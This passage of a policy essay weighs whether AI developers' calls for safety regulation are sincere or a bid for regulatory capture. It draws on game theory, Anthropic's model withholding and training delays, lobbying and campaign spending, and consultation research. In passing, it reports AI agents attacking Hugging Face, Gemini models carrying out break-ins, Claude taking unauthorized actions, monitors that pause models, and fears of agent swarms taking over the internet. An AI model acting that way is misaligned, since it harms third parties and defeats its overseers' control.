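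The same facts are the basis of the safety case for covering open-weight models. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it is a mistake nobody can undo. An exemption would favour the form of release with the weakest safeguards and let developers avoid the tests. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates answer Sacks by pointing to models that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain.

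The two sides disagree partly about how much danger publication adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that regulators should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They found that there was too little research at the time to estimate this risk well. Models have become far more capable since, so a low estimate from 2024 would be weak evidence about the risk of publishing a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

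Rules can address the danger without driving open models out of the market. A regulator could apply the same test to open and closed models before release, and block publication only when a model adds a severe risk that safeguards on a company's servers would have contained. Duties after release could apply only to copies the developer controls. The final version of California's SB 1047 took that approach, limiting its shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control. If a company lobbied to extend such a duty to every downloaded copy, whatever the model could do, LeCun could cite that specific clause to support his accusation.

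## Why a company might want rules that bind itself

A company can ask the government to regulate it even if it isn't trying to shut out competitors. It may want to be more careful but expect to lose customers to a less careful rival if it slows down alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both held back.

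### The race between two companies

Suppose two frontier developers can each either be cautious, spending a few extra months on safety work for a new model, or race to release it first. The table gives invented payoffs, with the first company's score listed first.

| | Second company is cautious | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **First company is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First company races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

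If the second company is cautious, the first gets 3 by being cautious too and 5 by racing. If the second races, the first gets 0 by being cautious and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the second company faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being cautious. A mutual promise to be cautious doesn't prevent this, because each company gains 2 by breaking the promise if the other keeps it.

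A large enough legal penalty for racing solves this problem. With a penalty of p, racing against a cautious rival yields 5 − p, which is less than the 3 from caution if p is above 2. Racing against a racing rival yields 1 − p, which is less than the 0 from caution if p is above 1. So a penalty above 2 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then choose caution, so neither pays the penalty and each gets 3 instead of 1.

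A penalty of 1.5 would be too small. Racing against a cautious rival would still yield 3.5, while two racers would lose half a point each. One company would probably race and treat the fine as a business expense, while the other held back and got nothing. If the regulator catches only half of those who race, the fine has to be above 4. A company that sincerely wants the race to slow should therefore want heavy penalties and real inspections. It should also want the rule to cover every serious rival, since a rule that bound it alone would leave it with 0 and the rival with 5. A company that hoped to burden its rivals would want wide coverage as well, which makes motives harder to judge.

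The payoffs can also be entirely commercial, because mutual caution might save the companies money on chips, salaries and lawsuits. The same table describes two petrol stations on the same road if "caution" means keeping prices high, and drivers are worse off when both stations do so. The table shows why a company might ask to be bound, but it leaves out the effects on the public. It also covers only a single round, and companies that deal with each other repeatedly have other ways to cooperate.

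Anthropic has used this reasoning to explain its own conduct. Until 24 February 2026, its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification for dropping the pledge was that a company that slowed down while others did not would leave the lead to less responsible developers and lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

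GovAI also reports a second, less flattering justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. A law that relied on companies' own declarations would give them the same incentive.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read that as an admission of commercial self-interest. It also fits the table, since competitors can all accept restraint only if none of them loses its position. But an equal slowdown also preserves the existing ranking, which makes it more attractive to Anthropic than to a developer in fifth place.

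### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how one rule can attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers could quietly reward them for it. Yandle argued that a regulation with both kinds of support is more likely to pass and to last.

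The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The bootleggers would be companies that steer safety rules to their own advantage. In Yandle's story the two are different people, but an AI developer can be both at once. It may employ researchers who fear the technology and salespeople who would like fewer competitors, and its chief executive may feel both ways.

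Decent evidence suggests that the fear is real. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026, writing that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". He also cites Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls its mission hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it builds the technology.

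A person can sincerely support regulation and also profit from it, and may not know which motive came first. For example, someone who believes that careful companies should lead, and who owns shares in one, has never had to choose between that belief and their financial interest.

A company's request for regulation is weak evidence of its motive, because companies that want safety and companies that want an advantage may be almost equally likely to make it. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a company mainly wants safety or mainly wants an advantage. If 90% of the safety-minded companies would ask for regulation, and 80% of the others, then hearing the request raises the probability of a safety motive from 50% to about 53%. An act that 60% of the safety-minded companies would perform, but only 10% of the others, would raise it from 50% to about 86%. These percentages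 are invented, but they illustrate why an observer should look for conduct that would leave a company worse off if it only wanted an advantage, such as supporting the clauses that hurt it most or giving up revenue before any law requires it.

### Sacks's challenge

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei published his call for pacing, David Sacks replied on X, "go ahead". In the post, which Townhall reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He said that if their unreleased models scared them, they could hold those models back without a new approval process or a suspension of antitrust law. The easiest way not to build superintelligence, he wrote, was for the two companies to agree not to. He added that slowing down would earn them goodwill for the next conversation about regulation, and that if they didn't, "we'll know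 this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Much of Sacks's criticism is hard to answer. In the essay he was responding to, Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone who believes that needs a good reason to keep building AI, because no law forces a developer to train its next model.

But Sacks's last conclusion doesn't follow. In the table, a company that truly prefers mutual caution races when there is no rule, and so does a company that cares only about market share. An observer therefore can't tell which kind a company is from the fact that it keeps racing, though they could learn something if it slowed down.

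Sacks could reply that the table describes a close race, while these two companies have a wide lead. That would change the numbers. If a leader could slow down while its rival raced and still get 2, because it stayed ahead, caution would beat the 1 it gets from racing. Racing would still pay against a cautious rival, but the fear of falling behind would no longer be an excuse. So the dispute is largely about how long a lead lasts. (His suggestion that the two companies simply agree raises a separate problem, since competition law may forbid such agreements, which is why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.)

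Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Other evidence mostly supports his view that leads are short. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months, and notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. It also reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, citing the company's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

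With figures like these, a company that stopped for a year on its own would probably lose most of its business. The figures don't rule out stopping for a month or two, which both companies say they have done.

### What the companies say they gave up

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of nine things Anthropic had done over the past year that looked like an attempt to win the race. They included enormous purchases of computing power, a secret team to design its own chips, and changes to its safety commitments. Calvin thought Anthropic's employees would have seen the same actions as proof of greed if OpenAI had taken them. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, picks out two of them: Anthropic turned away Chinese-controlled firms, and it held back Mythos, then its most capable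 model, for four months.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best evidence on the list. According to the Chinese report *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic had a Mythos-class model by February but gave it only to a few partners, for work on cyber defence, until its safeguards were ready in June. Amodei thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months. If leads are that short, holding the model back was a serious sacrifice.

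When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* raised a less generous explanation, asking whether talk of danger might be a cover for not having enough computing power to offer the model to everyone. A company that can't serve a product to the public loses little by withholding it. Outsiders can't settle this without Anthropic's records of its spare capacity that spring. Around 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, did get access, so the restriction also put Anthropic's best product in front of some of the world's richest customers.

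The next sacrifice was a delay of at least six weeks in training. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. As a crude estimate, if revenue kept growing at that rate and all the growth arrived six weeks late, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.7 billion on that quarter's figure. The real cost is probably lower, because existing models can still attract new customers and the idle chips can do other work. It could be higher if a rival released a model during the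 delay and customers stayed with it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that this is hard to check, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it listed the delay among the risks to investors. Five weeks later, it presented the delay as an example of responsibility. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. That seems right, and it makes the delay fairly credible, but it does much less to establish the reason.

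According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the reason given in October was that Anthropic wanted to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft before it went on. Stolen weights could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, but the weights are also the company's most valuable possession, and even a business with no interest in public safety would pay to protect them. Self-interest could also explain some of the other measures described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, such as restricted computing clusters and fixes for more than 18,000 internal security issues. It explains less well why the company moved more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Good engineers are scarce, and those who work on alignment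 or monitoring are not making the next model more capable.

Anthropic also said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company can restrain itself a little alone and much more if its rivals must do the same, but it is also consistent with a token gesture. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and hasn't said that anyone checks. An embedded evaluator could check by reading the logs of which projects used the new model, but thezvi reports that evaluators have so far had less access than employees.

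OpenAI has also accepted delays to its own work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. This is easier to verify than a training delay, because customers were expecting the model in October. OpenAI also paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) describes new monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have slowed or paused some work, "but neither is stopping".

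Some of their conduct suggests otherwise. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. According to Dagens PS, the company said its call for pacing concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, and Opus 5.5 was not one of them. That distinction fits the essay's emphasis on AI that builds better AI, but it also let Anthropic call for a slowdown without delaying the product it needed to compete with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it plans to use AI to improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it fails. thezvi also thinks Anthropic plays down in the prospectus how much it would give up for safety. It is at least suggestive that Amodei stressed the company's sacrifices more in his public writing than the company did to its investors.

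These actions are better evidence of sincerity than requests for regulation, but they are still weak evidence, because it is unclear how much the companies gave up and most of the measures also had some commercial use. Mythos and the cancelled OpenAI rollout are the strongest evidence, since in both cases a finished model stayed off the market.

### Listings, customers and publicity

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest such offering ever. Several critics think its warnings were aimed at investors. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, argues that by presenting themselves as the safest bet, the leading companies attract capital, chips and computing deals that smaller competitors then can't get. He calls the result a "moat". This is a plausible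 way to profit from talking about safety, but it isn't regulatory capture, because it works through reputation and needs no law.

Others point to timing. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, dismissed Anthropic's suggestion of a global pause in June as "cost-free" rhetoric "perfectly timed for the IPO", according to The Executive Brief. Tech Trenches observes that every major warning from Anthropic in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, though its author admits he can't prove anyone planned it. The coincidence is less striking than it sounds, because if a company has one such event a month, and "close" means within ten days on either side, about two-thirds of all dates are close to one. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that it has been asking for regulation for several years, and Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023 supports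 this. The IPO can't explain a position Anthropic held three years earlier, but it may have influenced when and how loudly the company repeated it.

The stock market's reaction is no clearer. AI shares fell sharply after the call for a slowdown in September, which is not what a company preparing to sell shares would want. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week training delay, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy it. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but we can't tell from the price whether they saw it as a selling point.

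A warning can also work as an advertisement, because saying that a model can break into any computer implies that it is very capable. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called claims of danger "hype & puffery" that is useful before a stock market listing. (Burry had his own financial interest the previous year, when his fund disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir.) Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI.

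This theory explains some warnings better than others. Predicting superintelligence makes the company that might build it look impressive, but admitting that its agents broke into someone else's servers mostly makes it look careless. Companies have not always volunteered such admissions. Google disclosed three break-ins by its Gemini models only after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired. The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus aren't good evidence of marketing either. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in these filings.

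Sacks prefers a simpler commercial explanation, that giving up some capability for reliability after the Hugging Face attack was just good business. Customers avoid unpredictable models, and a company whose product enables a serious cyberattack could face huge lawsuits. Anthropic partly agrees, since it told investors that the market would reward safe systems.

Markets and courts don't reward every kind of caution. If they did, safety laws would be unnecessary, and the companies' request for one would look more suspicious. A customer pays for a model that behaves well in the customer's own office, but has little reason to pay for protecting strangers or for controlling experiments inside the laboratory. Liability fails for the worst harms, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns. Commercial pressure probably explains much of the companies' work on reliability, but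 it leaves the largest risks mostly unaddressed.

### What a selfish motive proves

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which he means powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The subject is technical, the stakes are high, and a few companies hold much of the power. The public also strongly supports regulation, so there are many Baptists in Yandle's sense. Metcalf describes how captured safety rules could harm smaller developers and the public, and finds existing proposals for preventing those harms inadequate.

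The main strength of his warning is that it doesn't depend on proving that any company lied. If the opportunity for capture is large enough, someone will eventually take it, possibly a company that had no part in the original request for regulation. His argument that capture is likely is a reason to write a rule carefully, but it isn't evidence that a particular rule has been captured. To conclude that there should be no rule, one would also have to compare the harm from capture with the harm from leaving the race unregulated.

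A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It opposed restrictions for years, then came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it had good prospects of selling substitutes. Historians disagree about how much those prospects influenced its decision. Governments agreed on limits in Montreal the following year, and scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. It would have been a mistake to reject the treaty because DuPont stood to gain. Conversely, a sincere company can ask for a rule that is useless or that happens to ruin its competitors.

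Motive still matters because Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires some evidence of it, and because it helps predict what a company will do next. A company that wants the race to slow is likely to keep supporting a rule when legislators add heavier penalties and tougher inspections, while one that wants an advantage is likely to lose interest once the rule costs it more than it costs its rivals.

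## How companies influence what the rules say

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, someone alleging capture has to connect a departure from the public interest to something a company did to bring it about. A company can influence which problem legislators think they are solving, who sits in the legislature, what the draft says, what evidence officials read during a public consultation, and how strictly an agency applies the finished rule. Most of this happens in private, so researchers rely on interviews, news reports and the few documents companies are legally required to file.

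### What 17 interviews found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to a congressional staffer and a former one, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers, most of them American, but to nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

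| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power shape research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release a favourable selection |
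| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives because of their expertise or prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

Experts in four interviews mentioned donations and gifts. Only one expert mentioned deliberate delay, and only one mentioned giving officials more information than they can assess.

Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed the use of rules against competitors, and two of those played it down. One said AI developers weren't yet seeking such protection because they had not commercialised their products. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant to an industry with "billion-dollar training runs". The first reason no longer holds, because the leading developers now earn large revenues. The second still applies to a new frontier laboratory, but not to a small firm that adapts an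 open-weight model.

The experts mainly fear rules that are too weak, while the usual accusation against Altman and Amodei is that they want rules too demanding for anyone else to meet. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want a law to codify what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors up to the same level. Such a law could justify both concerns, because it would be too weak to change the leaders' behaviour and could still be expensive for a newcomer.

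*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, however, that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also says that lawyers, the healthcare industry, media companies and other groups might try to sway a central AI regulator because AI threatens their income. A regulator that gave in to them could harm both the public and AI developers.

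Interviews are a good way to learn how a channel of influence works, because much of what the experts described leaves no public record, but they can't measure how much influence the channel has. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and donations in four, but that doesn't mean agenda-setting is more powerful. The interviewer's list probably prompted some answers, the sample wasn't random, and developers had no chance to give their side. The interviews also took place before the fight over California's SB 1047 and before AI money entered elections on a large scale. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that companies had already captured US AI policy, and most of their interviewees didn't think they had.

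### Deciding what the problem is

A legislator who accepts a company's description of a problem will often accept its solution too. Companies hold workshops for officials on which harms matter most, and they promote their own safety policies as models for legislation. They also reach officials indirectly, through academics and journalists. University researchers who study large models often need a company's money or computing power. A company can fund scholars who already agree with it, without having to change anyone's mind, and their views then reach more people than those of equally honest scholars without funding.

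Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for these and other channels in the news. They drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions;
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own part of a company they regulate;
- market influence, such as a dominant company dictating standards;
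- evasion of the law;
- influence on research and public debate.

They then applied the taxonomy to 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article separately and noted every mechanism they saw. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

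The final count was 249 instances, and the largest categories were influence on research and debate and evasion of the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and interpreted them in contentious ways in 14%, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. In 49 articles, the readers also found at least one of 11 recurring arguments for the industry's position. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). All 11 favour less, later or more uniform regulation, or self-regulation. None resembles Altman's request for a licensing agency, so the study supports the fear of weak rules much more than the fear of rules that shut out rivals.

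These percentages depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. A count of news stories measures what journalists notice and print, and private meetings rarely make the news.

The taxonomy is also very broad. It includes hyping a technology and complaining of unfair rules as mechanisms of capture, though neither shows that any policy changed. A company that breaks copyright law has done something wrong, but it hasn't necessarily influenced a regulator. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't connect a mechanism to a regulatory outcome, so their call to treat capture as an emergency goes further than their evidence.

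### Extinction and present harms

Some critics think warnings of human extinction are a way of setting the legislative agenda. Legislatures have limited time and few members who understand AI. The critics argue that if companies fill that time with what future models might do, legislators will neglect harms that AI causes now, such as wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition or mistakes in military targeting. Rules for future models may cost a company little today, while rules on surveillance could end contracts it already has.

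Sarah Shoker's complaint about military uses of AI is one example. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about a related tactic, in which companies keep attention on generated text and images and say that police, military and surveillance uses have "nothing to do with us".

Governments can regulate both kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public places and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks. Some measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, help with either kind.

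Evidence also suggests that extinction warnings don't reduce public concern about AI's other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people for "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

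Legislatures can address fewer issues than the public can worry about, though, and the AI Act exempts military systems altogether. The tests Amodei proposes leave out surveillance and most military uses. Such omissions do harm only if the law displaces other rules, so federal preemption deserves close scrutiny from critics. A federal safety law that also cancelled state rules on face recognition or automated hiring would cause the displacement they fear. The published proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic would displace state law only on the risks that the federal law covers, though Anthropic admitted that the preemption wording in a bill it circulated privately was too imprecise.

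### Money for elections and lobbying

Companies and their investors can also influence who is elected to vote on a bill. In the 2026 midterm elections, the best-known group favoring lighter regulation was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, the group's main donors up to the end of March were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, who gave $12.5 million each.

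Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the group had already raised over $100 million. In its Federal Election Commission filing, the group declared that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and spent $11 million of it. The larger figure probably included pledges.

On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight. It had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. By late October, groups for looser regulation had spent about $36 million and groups for tighter oversight about $25.6 million, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections*. Much of the money for stricter rules comes from a company those rules would govern.

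Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first announced target. Think Big, a group funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million to keep him out of Congress, and he lost. One race can't show that the money decided the result, but other state legislators may still become more wary of sponsoring similar bills.

Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's. The donation is hard to reconcile with the company's support for mandatory evaluations, because Leading the Future generally opposes AI regulation. It is more consistent with the company's position on state laws, since Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override them. Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed.

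Lobbying costs the frontier developers much less than this. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a record for the company. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from an advocacy group, and the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Anthropic had reported only $100,000 for the first quarter of 2024, according to Legilist.

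Even so, Anthropic's latest lobbying spending is about 13 cents for every $1,000 of its revenue, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year. Its nine-month total is about $5.6 million, roughly a seventh of what it gave to Public First Action.

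Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on, but Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they don't show whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision, or whether its spending changed any decision. OpenAI listed safety oversight, security evaluations of its most advanced models, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Anthropic's list included export controls, children's online safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity. The missing positions are a serious gap because Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

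### Who knows enough to write the rule

People who draft AI rules need facts that companies hold, such as how much computation their models take to train. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a general pattern in which policymakers recognise their own ignorance and seek expertise from dominant companies that have a stake in the answer.

A company can benefit from this without lying. It can withhold technical details, publicise only the most appealing uses of its products, or keep the discussion on engineering questions. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics, which "feels like you're just losing". But officials who refused to talk to companies would probably write worse rules, and companies have an honest reason to help because badly designed regulation is bad for business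 too.

One European expert described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Anyone alleging regulatory capture needs examples like these, which concern specific clauses. The attempt to widen the exemption also shows that developers of open models can seek favours from legislators, as they accuse Anthropic of doing.

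Some of this knowledge reaches companies through people who used to work in government. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became involved in founding the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the AI Act. In the United States, Anthropic's in-house lobbyists in 2025 included former staff of the House Judiciary, House Homeland Security and Senate Judiciary committees, according to Legis1. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy.

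People also move from industry into government, as David Sacks did. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of staff moving between companies and government in the articles they examined. In four of those cases, the official owned a stake in a company while in office.

A company that hires a former official gains contacts and knowledge of procedure. An official who hopes for such a job may also go easy on a likely employer when drafting a rule. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules. Two others didn't think staff movement between government and industry was a major problem yet.

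Companies also pay for some technical advisers who work in government. The former staffer said extra expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That might be because of industry influence or because an office learned that a proposal wouldn't work, and an outsider couldn't tell which without knowing what the adviser said.

### What officials read in a consultation

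Before a US agency issues a binding rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. One worry is that companies overwhelm officials at this stage with technical evidence that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments, then compared groups of commenters while holding comment length constant.

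Tran and colleagues found the opposite of the pattern people worry about: universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses themselves. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations may divide the work between them.

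Businesses weren't unusual in citing their own work either. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, and 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. Preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 42% of the research citations, with no reliable difference between groups.

This is decent evidence that companies don't dominate the published evidence cited in written comments. It is much weaker evidence about their influence, because a company's most persuasive evidence may be internal data that nobody else can cite. Tran and colleagues did not measure what the agencies did with the comments, partly because many of the consultations have not led to a rule. They also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen officials' options, but a count of citations can't establish that, because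 a group can cite 50 sources that all support the same conclusion.

Research on other kinds of regulation is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

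### Enforcement

Wei and colleagues' experts said less about enforcement, because no government they studied was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. One expert pointed to Facebook, which had allowed advertisers to target housing adverts by race. The expert said that technology companies sometimes broke old rules for ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act, and that each year without enforcement made the practice seem more normal. The many evasions of law in Birhane and colleagues' sample suggest that this could happen again with AI.

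An agency that relies on companies for information may also need their help to discover violations. A company can answer the agency's questions slowly or incompletely, and outside auditors may have ties to the industry they assess. But weak enforcement isn't always capture, since an agency with too few engineers can fail without any company interfering. If companies had lobbied to keep the agency's budget small, the accusation of capture would be much stronger.

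### Remedies aimed at these channels

Disclosure is probably the easiest remedy, though most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that it would be enough. Its value depends on what companies must disclose. If lobbying reports had to state which clause a company wanted to change, and how, outsiders could check whether a company that endorses testing in public asks for exemptions in private. Researchers would not have to wait for lawsuits to make the documents public, as they did with Philip Morris. The requirement would have to cover trade associations and groups such as Build American AI, or companies could lobby through them.

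Publicly funded expertise addresses the dependence on companies more directly. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the agency that houses CAISI), and independent money for universities and think tanks. A government with its own engineers and computing power can test a company's claims. But it will struggle to match the industry's salaries, and the alternatives have drawbacks. Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, notes that borrowing staff from companies builds expertise but creates revolving-door concerns, and that the value of an advisory council depends on who sits on it.

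Strict limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving government could deter the engineers an agency most needs from joining. A narrower rule could stop former officials from lobbying their old office but still let them take technical jobs.

To counter agenda-setting, governments would have to involve other groups before anyone drafts a rule, while the framing of the problem is still open. More consultation would slow the process, which is a problem when AI changes every few months. It would cause less delay to require everyone who comments on a proposed rule to declare which of their cited studies they wrote or funded. Based on Tran and colleagues' figures, most of those declarations would come from a few dozen organisations.

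## How mild rules and voluntary promises can forestall stricter law

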